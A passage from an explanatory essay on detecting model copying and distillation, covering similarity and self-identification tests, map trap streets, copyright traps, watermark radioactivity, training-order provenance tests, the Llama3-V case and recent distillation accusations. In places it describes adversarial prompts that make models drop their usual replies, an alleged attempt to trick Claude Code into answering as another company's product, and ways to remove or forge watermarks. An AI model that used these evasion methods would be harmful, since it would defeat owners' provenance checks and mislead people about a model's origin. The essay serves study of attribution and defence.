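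Jiang attributes the similarity to the later stages of training, in which developers reward answers that people are likely to prefer. This is plausible, and such training would make separately developed models more alike without any copying. Models trained on one model's outputs could then resemble many other models as well.

This problem affects a similarity score that *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposed as a measure of distillation. A language model rated, from 1 to 5, how closely other models' answers resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and content. Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63.

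To check the score, Lee and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on their own evaluation data. On one set of questions, its score rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three. This confirms that imitation raises the score, at least on questions the student was trained on, but not that a high score must come from imitation.

Their results for two R1 students suggest otherwise. Lee and colleagues compared both with R1 and with OpenAI's o1-preview on maths problems:

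| Student | Similarity to R1, its teacher | Similarity to o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-based, 70 billion parameters | 3.78 | 3.76 |
| Qwen-based, 32 billion parameters | 3.77 | 3.65 |

The students were almost as similar to o1-preview as to R1, their actual teacher. R1 scored 4.68 against o1-preview, so a student that resembled one would also resemble the other. Whatever the cause of that similarity, the score is not a reliable way to tell which of the two models taught a student.

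### When a model calls itself by another's name

A chatbot that claims to be another company's product seems to reveal which model's outputs it was trained on. Lee and colleagues based a second test on this idea. They started with 50 prompts designed to make models drop their usual replies, and used a program to rewrite the prompts repeatedly to make them more effective. They asked models who had developed them, where their teams were based and similar questions. A strict score counted only replies in which the model falsely claimed to be another known model.

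GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious replies, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. But the strict scores also differed greatly between versions of the same model:

| Model | Pretrained version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.208 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.211 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.160 | 0.069 |
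| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.288 | 0.082 |

Lee and colleagues interpret the higher scores as a sign that pretrained models contain more distillation. A simpler explanation is that the web contains many conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT, and a pretrained model learns to continue such text. Instruction tuning then teaches the model its own name. The study itself suggests this explanation for Qwen2.5 7B, whose pretrained version often called itself GPT.

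The innocent explanation also fits Llama better. The pretrained Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.288, above DeepSeek-V3's 0.25, even though the study's similarity test put Llama among the least distilled models. False names therefore seem to depend heavily on how thoroughly a developer taught the model its identity.

Microsoft's Phi-4 shows the opposite problem. Its developers relied heavily on text from GPT models, but it did not get the highest score. It usually said that Microsoft, alone or with OpenAI, had developed it, and the test did not count these replies as false claims. Lee and colleagues suspect that its developers carefully selected the training examples about its identity. A developer can correct a name much more easily than hundreds of small habits of style, so a model that gives its own name may still have learned from another model's outputs.

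If unrelated pretrained models call themselves GPT in 20% of replies to such prompts, one such reply has a likelihood ratio of only 2.2 with c = 0.3. Asking again adds little evidence if the model has learned the wrong name, because the replies all have the same cause.

A false claim to be a less common model could be stronger evidence of copying. In the strict test, 32% of Qwen-Max's false claims involved Claude, whereas the Qwen2.5 models mostly mentioned GPT. If conversations with Claude were much rarer on the web than conversations with GPT, accidental exposure to them would be a less likely explanation. But the study did not measure how often a model trained on ordinary web text would claim to be Claude, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio from it.

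An investigator could estimate that rate by giving the same prompts to models trained on web text from the same period. The best controls would be models whose developers have published their training data, because anyone can search that data for chatbot conversations. The controls should also match the suspect in whether they are pretrained or instruction-tuned.

Even if the student gave a false name much more often than the background rate, that would not show how the teacher's text reached it. Its developer may have bought access from the teacher's owner and collected the answers, or may have had no dealings with the owner and downloaded a public collection of conversations that other people had shared. The student would have learned from the teacher's outputs in both cases.

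## What do planted errors and recorded random choices add?

An investigator who relies on natural mistakes has to estimate how often unrelated models would make them. Someone who expects copying can largely avoid having to make this estimate by planting an item that nobody else has any reason to produce. Mapmakers have done this since at least the 1920s, and developers can now plant similar marks in the text their models write. A test published in 2025 instead uses a random choice that developers already make, the order of their training data.

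### Trap streets and invented entries

A trap street is a fake street, or a real one with a false bend, that a mapmaker draws to catch anyone who copies the map. People who had worked for map companies told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Can you spot a town that isn't?*, that a trap might also be a number with no purpose or a made-up town, as long as it didn't get motorists lost. Editors of reference books set traps too. The 1975 *New Columbia Encyclopedia* had an entry on Lillian Virginia Mountweazel, a photographer who never existed.

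Two surveyors might both misplace a real street because they used the same faulty plan, but they would hardly both invent the same one. The background rate of a planted item is therefore close to zero, which makes a match far more valuable. The table uses the matching formula, (1 − c) + c/q, with one in a million as an illustrative rate for a planted item:

| Share of the source's answers that a copy repeats (c) | Rare natural mistake (q = 0.02) | Planted item (q = 0.000001) |
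|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15.7 | 300,000 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 10,000 |

If a copy repeats only 1% of its source, a shared natural mistake provides almost no evidence of copying, but a shared planted item is still very strong evidence. Planted items are especially useful for detecting output training, since a student may repeat few of its teacher's answers.

An invented name can still have a high background rate. If a mapmaker invents a street called Park Lane, someone else may choose the same name. Drawing the name at random is safer. There are about 309 million strings of six letters, so a mapmaker who picks one this way can calculate the chance of a coincidence without testing controls.

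The publisher also needs proof that it planted the item deliberately. Google Maps once showed a settlement called Argleton in empty fields in Lancashire, and it remains unclear whether this was a trap or a mistake. A dated list of traps, made before publication, would settle such a question and stop an accuser from counting only the traps that reappeared. Accurate information can also reveal copying if nobody else has it, as in the 2024 dispute over a model called Llama3-V.

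### Traps in court

American judges already accepted accidental errors as evidence of copying in the nineteenth century. In a case about two directories of fashionable New Yorkers, Judge Wallace held that the same errors in both raised a presumption of copying that only clear evidence could overcome.

Planted entries made the inference of copying stronger. In *RL Polk & Co. v. Musser* (1952), a directory of Lebanon, Pennsylvania, listed more than 47,000 names of people and streets, including ten people and four streets that a rival publisher had invented. The defendants did not explain how the invented names got there, and the court concluded that one of their employees must have copied them.

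The court noted that other judges had gone further and inferred widespread copying from such traps. That inference depends on how many traps the publisher set. If the publisher set fourteen and all of them reappear, the copier probably took most of the book, but if it set a thousand and only fourteen reappear, the copier may have taken very little.

The dispute between Rockford Map Publishers and Directory Service Company of Colorado provides both numbers. Rockford made plat maps, which show the location, size and ownership of parcels of land, according to Judge Easterbrook's (1985) appeal ruling. Its staff traced aerial photographs and read deeds to find the boundaries and owners, according to Casebriefs' *Rockford Map Publishers, Inc. v. Directory Service Company Of Colorado, Inc*. They also added false middle initials to some owners' names. These initials spelled the company's name when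 read down the page.

Rockford won its case against Directory Service. According to LSD.Law, Directory Service had enlarged Rockford's map and given it to an agent as a worksheet. The agent had to check each parcel against public records, ticking correct entries in green and correcting others in red. Even so, Directory Service's maps repeated 54 of the 56 false initials. A mapmaker who added initials at random would match about two on average. The check evidently removed very few of the false initials, probably because an initial is easy to overlook.

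A plaintiff can prove copying with planted errors and still lose the case. Rural Telephone Service, a Kansas utility, sued Feist Publications, which had used Rural's listings in a directory covering a wider area. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co.* (1991), 1,309 of Feist's 46,878 listings were identical to Rural's, including four that Rural had invented to detect copying. The lower courts found for Rural, but the Supreme Court reversed their decision.

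Feist argued that copyright did not protect the information it had taken, and the Supreme Court agreed. Copyright requires originality, however much work a compiler does, and an alphabetical list of names, towns and telephone numbers had none. The four fictitious listings were good evidence of copying, but Feist did not base its defence on having collected the listings itself, and the outcome depended on whether the copying was allowed.

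### Road widths and the £20 million settlement

In March 2001 the Automobile Association (AA), a British motoring organisation that publishes maps, settled a copyright claim by Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency. In *AA copyright breach settlement (FOI231143)* (2023), Ordnance Survey explained that its "fingerprinting" method of detection had involved comparing the two sets of maps and looking for its own distinctive styling. It also pointed to a newspaper interview in which its spokesman had said it did not plant mistakes because "it would mislead our customers".

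One of these features was the width at which roads were drawn, an arbitrary choice, according to Osborne Clarke's *AA loses way in map dispute*. Unlike an invented street, a road width can easily match by chance, so the case needed many such features together.

The AA had denied infringement, but its owner, Centrica, eventually accepted that the AA had used Ordnance Survey originals to make its own maps, and agreed to pay £20 million over two years. Estates Gazette's *AA map copyright dispute settled* reports more than 500 publications, with over 300 million copies printed. Because the parties settled, no judge ruled on how reliable the fingerprinting was.

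A guide from the Archaeology Data Service lists error matching among the ways Ordnance Survey detects copying. This doesn't contradict the spokesman's denial, since accidental errors can also expose a copy. But Ordnance Survey itself says the AA case rested on style.

### Agloe and Bing

In the 1920s Otto Lindberg, who founded the map company General Drafting, and his assistant Ernest Alpers put a fictitious hamlet on a map of New York State and called it "Agloe", a rearrangement of their initials. Around 1950 someone built a shop there and called it the Agloe General Store because the name was on the map. As the story is usually told, the mapmaker Rand McNally later printed Agloe too and, when accused of copying, replied that the place now existed.

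Once the store opened, a surveyor could record Agloe without seeing General Drafting's map, so Agloe's background rate was no longer close to zero. The same can happen to a false fact that a developer plants in a model's answers. If people repeat the fact on the web, other developers may train their models on those pages, and the fact becomes much weaker evidence of copying from the original model.

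A trap can also reveal that copying happened by a different route from the one the accuser suspected. In late 2010 Google suspected that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was copying its results. Google's engineers chose about 100 searches that hardly anyone would make, such as "hiybbprqag", and made Google show an unrelated page as the top result for each. About twenty engineers then ran these searches at home, using Microsoft's browser with the Bing toolbar installed, and clicked on the planted results. Within a few weeks, Bing returned the planted page for seven to nine of the searches.

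Even seven matches ruled out coincidence, because nothing connected the nonsense words with the pages. When Google published the results in February 2011, it accused Bing of copying. Microsoft replied that it collected data on what consenting users searched for and clicked on, and that this was one of many signals Bing used to rank pages. Google's engineers had supplied that kind of data. The test showed that information from Google's results reached Bing, but it could not show that Microsoft had collected the results directly from Google's site. To tell these two routes apart, Google could have planted a second set of results and made those searches only in a browser that sent nothing to Microsoft.

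A developer who finds planted text in a rival's model can't tell from the text alone how the rival got it. If the developer gave each customer's answers a different mark, a match would at least show which customer's account the text came from.

### Hidden passages in training text

For language models, the closest equivalent to a trap street is a passage that an author hides in a document to find out whether a developer trains on it. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested such passages with the team that trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model CroissantLLM on 3 trillion tokens.

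They put a different trap in each of 7,500 public-domain books. Some traps were excerpts from the book itself, but most were passages they generated with another model, Llama 2. They inserted each generated passage between one and 1,000 times, and the training program went through the text twice.

A model usually gives a higher probability to text it has trained on. Meeus and colleagues therefore calculated CroissantLLM's average prediction score on each trap, where lower means better predicted, and divided it by Llama 2's score to allow for passages that any model would find easy. They compared the results with those for similar passages that they had left out of the training text. The table gives the AUC, for which guessing scores 0.5:

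| Length of trap | 10 repetitions | 100 repetitions | 1,000 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only long traps repeated very many times were reasonably detectable. Two existing methods that use no traps, and instead look for signs that a model has memorised a book, had AUCs of just 0.513 and 0.524 on the same model. Among the longest and most repeated traps, those with less predictable wording were easier to detect, with the AUC rising from about 0.65 for the most predictable to about 0.8 for the least.

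An AUC of 0.748 is too low to support an accusation based on one book. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, a test with a 1% false positive rate would detect only about 8% of the traps. If results for different books were independent, a publisher who put a separate trap in each of twenty books could average the results and detect training on the whole set about 97% of the time. But repeating a 100-token trap a thousand times adds 100,000 tokens to a book, roughly doubling the length of the average book in the experiment.

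These repetitions would make a printed book unreadable, so Meeus and colleagues suggest that online publishers spread them across many articles and hide them from readers. They confirmed that a program that collects web pages picked up a trap from an invisible part of a page. A developer who removes repeated passages from the training text would still delete most of the copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) tries to avoid this by planting many slightly different versions of a passage instead of exact repeats.

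A random choice can also give an author an exact false positive rate. The author generates 1,000 similar passages, picks one at random to publish and keeps the rest private. Because the pick was random, a model that has never seen the published passage has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it the best score relative to Llama 2's score, however the model works and whatever else it trained on.

### Watermarks that pass to students

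Customers would notice if a chatbot repeated a meaningless passage in its answers. A watermark is harder to notice because it only slightly favors some acceptable words over others. In the usual method, a program combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to select a random part of the vocabulary, called the green list. It then makes the model somewhat more likely to choose a green token. The green list changes from one position to the next, so a reader sees no pattern, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

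In an example from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a passage has 28 green tokens, where ordinary text would have nine on average. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each position, the passage is about 36 tokens long, and someone writing without the key would use that many green tokens about once in 22 billion times.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a student picks up these preferences from its teacher's text. A watermarked Llama 2 model wrote 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, and the original Llama, which has different weights, was fine-tuned on them. In other versions of the training text, only some of the examples had the watermark.

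The student's preference for green tokens is usually too weak to detect in a single answer. When Sander and colleagues could see the student's token probabilities, they fed it watermarked text and checked at each of 225,000 positions whether its most likely next token was green. About 25% should be green if the student wasn't trained on watermarked text. In a sample this large, 25.4% gives a p-value of 1 in 100,000, which is the chance that such a student would score at least that high. When they could see only the student's replies, they scored 600,000 tokens, which takes roughly 10,000 questions.

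The share of watermarked text needed depended on how much the teacher's owner knew:

| Does the owner have the text the student's developer received? | Access to the student | Watermarked share of training text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Token probabilities | 1% | Below 10^−30 |
| Yes | Replies only | 1% | Below 10^−10 |
| No | Token probabilities | 5% | Below 10^−5 |
| No | Replies only | 10% | About 10^−5 or less |

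These are strong results for output training, which is hard to detect from natural mistakes. They also show how a test with a known background rate can fail, because a student may repeat green tokens from a watermarked prompt. Sander and colleagues tested students that had never trained on watermarked text. When they counted each distinct phrase in the replies once, but included phrases that the student could have taken from the prompt, the average p-value was below 10^−30. When they also left out tokens that followed a phrase from the prompt, the average was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

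The watermark was also harder to detect in text unlike the student's training data. After training on watermarked English, the p-value was below 10^−50 in English but about 1 in 130 in the other tested language where the watermark was weakest. Detection was also harder when the green list depended on more of the previous tokens. In a smaller test on replies, the p-value was about 10^−44 with one previous token and about 0.04 with four. A particular sequence of four tokens seldom recurs, so the student has little chance to learn which token should follow it.

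*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that students could learn to write watermarked text themselves but lost the ability after fine-tuning on ordinary text. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student again on human-written text, however, the p-value rose from 10^−15 to 10^−8, which is still very strong evidence. A watermark may become too weak to identify a single passage as the student's work but still be detectable over thousands of tokens.

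Watermarking has since moved into commercial use. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) cites Anthropic's August 2026 description of the text watermark in its Claude models. The paper itself studies students that never see the teacher's text. The student writes its own answers and the teacher only scores them, but the scores still pass on a mark, which appears in how the student's answers are written and how it solves problems. The mark remained detectable after further training, though targeted removal weakened it more than that training did.

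### The order of the training data

Developers normally shuffle their training data, and the training program can record the resulting order exactly. The order is arbitrary because it has no effect on what is true or well written. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this record to test whether one model derives from another's weights. A palimpsest is a parchment on which older writing is still faintly visible beneath newer writing. A model similarly retains traces of all its training text, and the traces of later passages are stronger.

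Christopher Potts, one of the paper's authors, explains the effect in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (2026). When the model OLMo-2 7B trained once on a new passage, its prediction score on that passage (lower is better) fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then drifted back up to between 2.50 and 2.55 over the next 175. If the upward drift continues, a passage from near the end of training should on average have a slightly better score than one from the beginning.

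The developers of Pythia, a family of open models, had reported that the passages their models could recite came about equally often from the start and the end of training. Potts thinks they missed an effect of training order because they counted a passage as memorised only if the model could recite it, and training can make a passage more probable without making the model able to recite it.

The test has four steps:

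1. The developer takes a random sample of training passages and notes when the original model saw each one.
2. The developer obtains the probability that the suspect gives to each passage.
3. To allow for passages that are easy to predict, the developer compares this with the probability from an unrelated reference model.
4. The developer calculates whether the later passages tend to have the higher adjusted probabilities.

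If the suspect is independent, every shuffle of the passages is equally likely to match its probabilities. Five passages have 120 possible orders, so the chance of a perfect match by luck is one in 120. With ten passages, it is about one in 3.6 million. Real matches are much weaker, with correlations typically between 0.001 and 0.1, where 1 is a perfect match. Reaching a p-value of 10^−8 would take about 12,600 passages at a correlation of 0.05 and about 315,000 at 0.01.

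This test can reliably distinguish a derivative from an independent model that learned from the same text, which a comparison of answers can't. One Pythia model's probabilities were clearly correlated with the order of its training data. A second Pythia model learned from nearly the same text in a different order, and its probabilities were not correlated with the first model's order.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that other developers had made from Pythia and OLMo models by fine-tuning or averaging weights. The tests used about 100,000 tokens of training text for each Pythia derivative and 5 million for each OLMo derivative. The p-value was 10^−8 or lower for all but six models.

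The three least detectable Pythia derivatives had become much worse at predicting text. They gave each correct next token an average probability of between 0.4% and 1.1%, compared with about 5% for the original models. Heavy retraining can therefore hide a model's ancestry, but in these cases it also made the model much less worth copying.

The test also exposed a mistake in the documentation of a widely used Pythia research model. The model's name and description indicate that its developers trained it on text with duplicates removed, but its probabilities matched the order of the text in the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10^−60.

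The test can also work when an operator doesn't reveal token probabilities, because the developer can estimate them from the suspect model's replies. Testing is much harder when the developer can't query the model and has only text it has already generated. One method counts phrases that the text shares with early and late parts of the training data. Even for an unmodified Pythia model, this method needed 6.4 million tokens to reach a median p-value of 0.002.

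The other method repeats the last part of the original model's training with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the text is more probable under the model trained in the original order. For text by an OLMo-2 model with 7 billion parameters, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave values above 0.06. These p-values are approximate, and retraining a large model takes a lot of computation.

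All the derivatives in the main test started from the original model's weights. A student model that starts from other weights and learns only from the original's answers never encounters the original training order directly, so a negative result would not rule out training on those answers.

### Costs and ways around the marks

Traps and watermarks have to be in place before the copying happens. A company that began watermarking in 2026 can't use the watermark to trace answers it sold in 2025. The training-order test can work on older models because it doesn't alter the text or the weights, but only if the developer kept a record of the order of the training data.

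Planted falsehoods can also harm the people who rely on the source. Other websites listed businesses and weather forecasts for Argleton, presumably because they trusted the map data. Rand McNally told The Christian Science Monitor that it did not use fictitious places because it wanted its maps to be as accurate as possible. A false answer about a medicine could do far more damage than a false bend in a road, so a watermark made by choosing between acceptable words is much better for a chatbot.

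The same freedom of wording makes a watermark easier to remove. A developer could have another model paraphrase the teacher's answers, keeping the information but changing many of the words. Sander and colleagues expect rephrasing to weaken the trace, but argue that a large enough sample might still reveal it.

Someone could also forge the evidence. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* identifies the risk that a student model that has learned a company's watermark can write harmful text that appears to come from that company. A dishonest accuser could also sort passages by the probabilities a rival's model gives them and present the result as an old training order. The resulting p-value would be very small but invalid, because its calculation assumes that the order is genuine.

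A developer can guard against this suspicion by publishing a cryptographic hash of the training order before the rival's model appears. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same code. The developer would still have to reveal enough of the order for someone else to repeat the test, but many companies keep their training data secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the order, such as the sequence in which the model was trained on Wikipedia articles.

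## What part have shared errors played in real disputes over copied models?

Shared errors helped expose Llama3-V as a copied model in 2024. In the larger disputes of 2025 and 2026, American companies accused Chinese ones of training on their models' outputs. The evidence the American companies described came mainly from customer accounts, and hardly any of it came from comparing the models' answers.

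### A script that no other model could read

In May 2024, a Stanford team announced Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. According to TechNode, the team claimed that for only $500 it could train a model better than OpenAI's GPT-4V. Social media users soon noticed that Llama3-V closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The Hugging Face discussion thread *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work* (2024) contains one user's complaint and the MiniCPM team's findings.

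MiniCPM could read characters written on bamboo during China's Warring States period (475–221 BC), an experimental feature that its developers had not announced. The team had labelled scans of the excavated relics itself and had not published them, so no other developer should have been able to train on them.

The team gave 1,000 of these images to several models built on Meta's Llama 3 and compared the readings. Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same reading for 87% of the images. No other pair of models agreed on a single one. Llama3-V made 236 mistakes and MiniCPM made 194, with an overlap of 182. The remaining counts follow from these:

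| | MiniCPM right | MiniCPM wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-V right | 752 | 12 |
| Llama3-V wrong | 54 | 182 |

The team didn't say whether the 182 overlapping mistakes were identical readings or only failures on the same images. They can't all have been identical, because an 87% match means about 870 identical readings, and 752 of those were correct. That leaves about 118 identical wrong readings. On the other 64 or so images that both models got wrong, their readings differed.

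### How much the bamboo test proves

If the two models had failed independently, they would have shared about 236 × 194/1,000 = 46 failures. They actually shared 182, about four times as many, but hard images could explain the difference. Suppose 250 of the images were faint or damaged and all the failures fell among them. Two independent models would then share about 236 × 194/250 = 183 failures, almost exactly what the team found.

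The identical wrong readings are harder to explain. The models gave the same wrong reading on 118 of the 182 images, an error agreement of 0.65. The average on Helm is nearly as high, at 0.60, but Helm's questions have only three wrong options, while a model reading a character can answer with any character it knows. Even if each image had only twenty plausible wrong readings, all equally likely, independent models would agree on about nine of the 182.

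Some characters probably have one obvious lookalike, so the true background rate could be higher. We can't estimate how much higher from the other Llama 3 models, because they couldn't read the script at all. A proper control would be a second model trained separately on the same images, which only the MiniCPM team had.

The other models are better controls for the 752 shared right answers. None of them correctly read any of the 806 characters that MiniCPM did, so the background rate for one such model is below about 0.4% at the 95% confidence level. With c = 0.3, a single shared right reading has a likelihood ratio of about 80, compared with 1.016 for a common right answer. The 752 ratios can't be multiplied, because a model that has learned the script will read hundreds of characters correctly. But as a group, these right answers are very strong evidence that Llama3-V's ability came from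 the MiniCPM team's work in some way.

Right answers alone don't show how Llama3-V came to read the script. Someone could have leaked the images, and a model trained on them would have read most of the characters correctly. But it would probably have made more mistakes of its own, so the 118 identical wrong readings count against a leak. Output training is also unlikely, because the Llama3-V team would have had to ask MiniCPM about a script that nobody outside the MiniCPM team knew it could read. Weight derivation explains both the right and the wrong readings, since a copy of the weights would include this hidden ability even if the copier didn't know about it.

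The MiniCPM team also tested a second unannounced feature, an agent for using websites, and found that the two models made identical errors in a format the team had only recently defined. The team gave no counts for this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the bamboo test.

### Code, weights and an apology

Before the bamboo characters became part of the dispute, the user who complained had noticed that Llama3-V's code looked like MiniCPM's with the variables renamed and some of the layout changed. The two models also had the same tokenizer, the file that determines how a model divides text into tokens, and it included special tokens that the MiniCPM team had newly defined.

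According to the complaint, the Llama3-V developers replied that their tokenizer came from an earlier model, MiniCPM-V 2. The user pointed out that MiniCPM-V 2's tokenizer was a different file of a different size. It also predated Llama 3's release, while the disputed tokenizer was Llama 3's with a few additions.

Llama3-V's developers had credited a published design called LLaVA-UHD, which could have been a common source for both models. But the user said that Llama3-V matched MiniCPM where MiniCPM departed from LLaVA-UHD, such as in how it marks the position of each part of an image. An editor comparing manuscripts would reject a proposed common source for the same reason.

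The MiniCPM team then found that it could run Llama3-V's weights with MiniCPM's own code and settings after changing the parameter names. The team also followed another user's instructions to add random noise to MiniCPM, and the noised version gave nearly the same results as Llama3-V on the bamboo test. Llama3-V's extra mistakes fit the explanation that it was a noised copy of MiniCPM. It misread 54 characters that MiniCPM read correctly and correctly read only 12 that MiniCPM misread, and random changes to a trained model should spoil more answers than they improve. The team was cautious, and put a question mark after its suggestion that Llama3-V was a noised copy.

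Two of the three authors, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, withdrew the model and apologised publicly for failing to check that the work was original. They said the third author had written the code, and that they had promoted the work without knowing about MiniCPM. Their apology doesn't describe how the copying happened, and TechNode doesn't include the third author's account.

Anyone could check much of this evidence by comparing the code or running one model's weights in the other's program. The Llama3-V page had disappeared from Hugging Face, but the MiniCPM team uploaded a copy of the weights and noted that several thousand people had already downloaded them. The bamboo test was harder to repeat because the images were still private. The shared errors therefore strengthened an already strong case, especially against the suggestion that the two teams had merely followed the same published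 design.

### Two models that almost never differed

A much closer match has not led to any public dispute. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two models. The models had about 3,090 missed questions in common, roughly 22% of the total, and gave different wrong answers to only about four of them. Two separately developed models that agreed on 74% of such questions, the rate predicted for a fairly accurate pair, would have given different wrong answers to about 800.

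For comparison, Kim and colleagues mention two Llama models, one of which appears to be a version of the other that can also process images. The two models had an error agreement of 0.97. When both were wrong, they gave different answers more than twenty times as often as text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 did.

Chance is not a reasonable explanation, and output training alone would be unlikely to produce such a close match. Several possibilities remain:

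- The companies may have had an agreement that allowed one to offer the other's model under its own name.
- Both models may be nearly unchanged versions of a third.
- One may derive from the other's weights, with very little further training and with or without a licence.
- The leaderboard may have sent both sets of questions to the same model by mistake, or saved one model's answers under both names.

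The last possibility matters because Kim and colleagues analysed the leaderboard's saved answers, so any mistake in those records would have carried over into their results. If someone had saved the same file twice, there should be no differences, but there are about four. The same model can answer a few questions differently on a second run, so these differences would be consistent with the questions having been sent to the wrong model.

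The match doesn't favour any of these explanations strongly enough to justify accusing either company. Asking both models new questions would show whether the leaderboard had made a mistake, provided both were still available. If their answers still matched almost perfectly, only the companies' records could show whether they had an agreement.

### Accusations based on customer accounts

The best-known accusations are that companies without access to a model's weights trained on its outputs. Early in 2025, soon after DeepSeek's chatbot became the most popular free iPhone app, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation. DeepSeek was among the companies OpenAI had investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. According to Just Security, OpenAI later told a US House committee that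 DeepSeek employees had written programs to collect outputs from American models and had used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, gives more detail. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | What the requests sought | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
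|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, computer vision | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched its public product plans |

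Anthropic also cites internet addresses and, for DeepSeek, shared payment methods and synchronised requests. None of this evidence comes from the accused companies' models. Anthropic uses the term "behavioral fingerprinting" for systems that look for suspicious patterns in customers' requests.

If these records are accurate, they show who obtained Claude's answers and how, which shared errors can't show. They are weaker evidence of what happened to the answers afterwards. A company's engineers might use Claude to write ordinary software, which would also create traffic from the company even if no model was trained on Claude's outputs. In DeepSeek's case, some requests were for Claude to grade answers. A student model rewarded according to Claude's grades might never be trained on Claude's own wording, so it would have little opportunity to learn Claude's rare mistakes.

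The evidence of training is strongest for MiniMax. Anthropic says it detected the activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during this period, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. We would expect this from a company collecting training data, although customers who want the best model also switch quickly.

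Anthropic says it published the post to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome. But the post describes the records without reproducing them, so outsiders can't check how Anthropic connected the accounts to the companies. Such a check matters because some of the traffic came through resellers that, by Anthropic's account, mixed it with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and uses the accusations to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. These interests don't make the accusations false, but they are a reason to want independent confirmation.

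Not all the accused companies are Chinese. According to Engadget, when OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models from the coding company Cursor, it said Elon Musk had admitted under cross-examination to training xAI's models on OpenAI's outputs. Such an admission is better evidence than most comparisons of answers, though it doesn't show how much the training affected the models.

### What the American agencies published

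In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed the American models that each had allegedly used. For example, they said Moonshot had used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

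The agencies' warning signs again concern accounts. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), they include round-the-clock use without normal human pauses, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, and groups of accounts that act together. A company can use these signs to find suspicious customers, but not to identify which model a customer is training.

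At least one of the agencies' lists contains a mistake or is missing an explanation. It includes GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies date R1 to early 2025. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the original R1 can't have learned from GPT-5. Readers can find this problem by comparing dates, but they would need the underlying records to check most of the other entries.

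The agencies also accuse MiniMax of trying to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, into responding as if it were a MiniMax product. If MiniMax then trained a student model on replies that used the MiniMax name, asking that model who made it would not reveal Claude's role.

The Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on the country's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies advised companies to secretly alter their answers to customers they suspect of distillation, to make the answers less useful for training. The Next Web criticised this advice because an innocent customer would get worse answers and never find out. A company could also make random, harmless changes to its answers, keep a dated record of them, and later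 check a rival's model for them as signs of copying.

### OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI described an attempt to extract reasoning that its models don't show to customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation", the company's term for unauthorised distillation. According to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and later found related activity by a network of over 15,000 users.

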